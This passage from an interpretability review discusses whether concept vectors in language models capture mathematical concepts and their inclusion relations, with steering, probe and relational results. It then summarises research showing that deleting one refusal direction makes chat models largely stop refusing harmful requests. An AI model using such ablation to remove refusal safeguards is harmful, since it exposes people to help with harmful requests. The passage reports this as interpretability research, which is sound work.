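It is hard to tell what an emotion vector misses because emotions have no exact definitions. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* uses the exact definitions of mathematical concepts for a stricter relational test. It builds mean-difference vectors for 201 concepts, including structures such as groups and rings.

Steering gave weak results. On ordinary arithmetic questions, adding a concept vector at 30% of a typical activation's length moved that concept's score in the intended direction for 48 of 53 concepts in a 32-billion-parameter model and 36 of 53 in a 7-billion-parameter model. Chance would give about 26 or 27. But the score was the component of the finished text's activation along the same vector, and the text itself barely changed. In a related test, an AI judge detected a difference when inserting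 one sentence about a concept raised the score by 0.15 standard deviations, but not when steering raised it by 0.21. Stronger steering made the text incoherent.

One explanation is that reading and writing a concept involve different directions. In the two models studied, emotion vectors had average cosine similarities of 0.06 and 0.09 with the direction that most increases the probability of the concept's name. For mathematical concepts, the medians were only 0.02 and 0.01. The study's suggested explanation for this difference is that the most likely next words in a mathematical text are often connecting words, which would be much the same whatever the concept, whereas an emotion affects the tone of nearly every sentence. This hypothesis is plausible but hasn't been tested directly.

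The relational test covered 97 structures in four models. Concepts that are close in mathematics had similar vectors, but the vectors didn't show which concept includes the other. If they did, texts about a narrower concept, such as squares, should score higher on the vector for a broader one, such as rectangles, than texts about the broader concept score on the narrower one's vector. This happened in only 54% to 59% of pairs, which was indistinguishable from chance. The vectors captured only the symmetric part of the relations, the part that stays the same when two concepts swap places. Word statistics from the same texts captured that part at least as well, and nothing was left after the study subtracted what those statistics explained.

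The models did contain the missing information. A probe ranked true statements that an object belongs to a structure above near misses, such as calling a non-abelian group abelian, about 85% of the time in the smaller model and 98% in the larger one. A mean-difference vector also did well when it was built from questions about objects and read at the token that names the object. So the problem lies in the texts and token positions used for the original vectors, and perhaps not in mean differences as such. As is usual with probes, the probe result shows that the information is readable but not that the model relies on it.

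The study tested steering in two models, both from the Qwen family. Three of the four models in the relational test were trained on output from DeepSeek's R1, and the fourth was the base model for one of those three. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among four unrelated models would be.

### Removal across models

The strongest evidence from removing a direction concerns refusal. Arditi and colleagues (2024) studied 13 chat models. When they deleted one direction from each model's activations at every layer and token, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless ones. For each model, the researchers chose the direction that worked best on separate prompts, so the effect looks somewhat larger than it would with a fixed choice. A bigger uncertainty is what the direction represents. It might carry the decision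 to refuse or something that refusal depends on, such as recognising that a request is harmful, and removing it would stop refusals in either case.

| Test | Concept | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Three persona traits | Two open models, one team |
| Prediction | Emotions and preferences | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Removal | Refusal | 13 chat models, one team |
| Relations | Emotional valence | Claude and three open models, three teams |
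| Relations | Emotional arousal | Claude, with inconsistent results in three open models |
| Relations | Which mathematical concept includes another | Absent from the vectors in four related models, one study |

None of these studies ran prediction, removal and relational tests on the same direction in several model families. Valence would be a good candidate, because researchers already have the vectors for Gemma and Apertus. They could remove the valence direction from each model, separately remove a control direction along which activations vary as much, and see whether only removing the valence direction makes unsteered stories less happy or sad.
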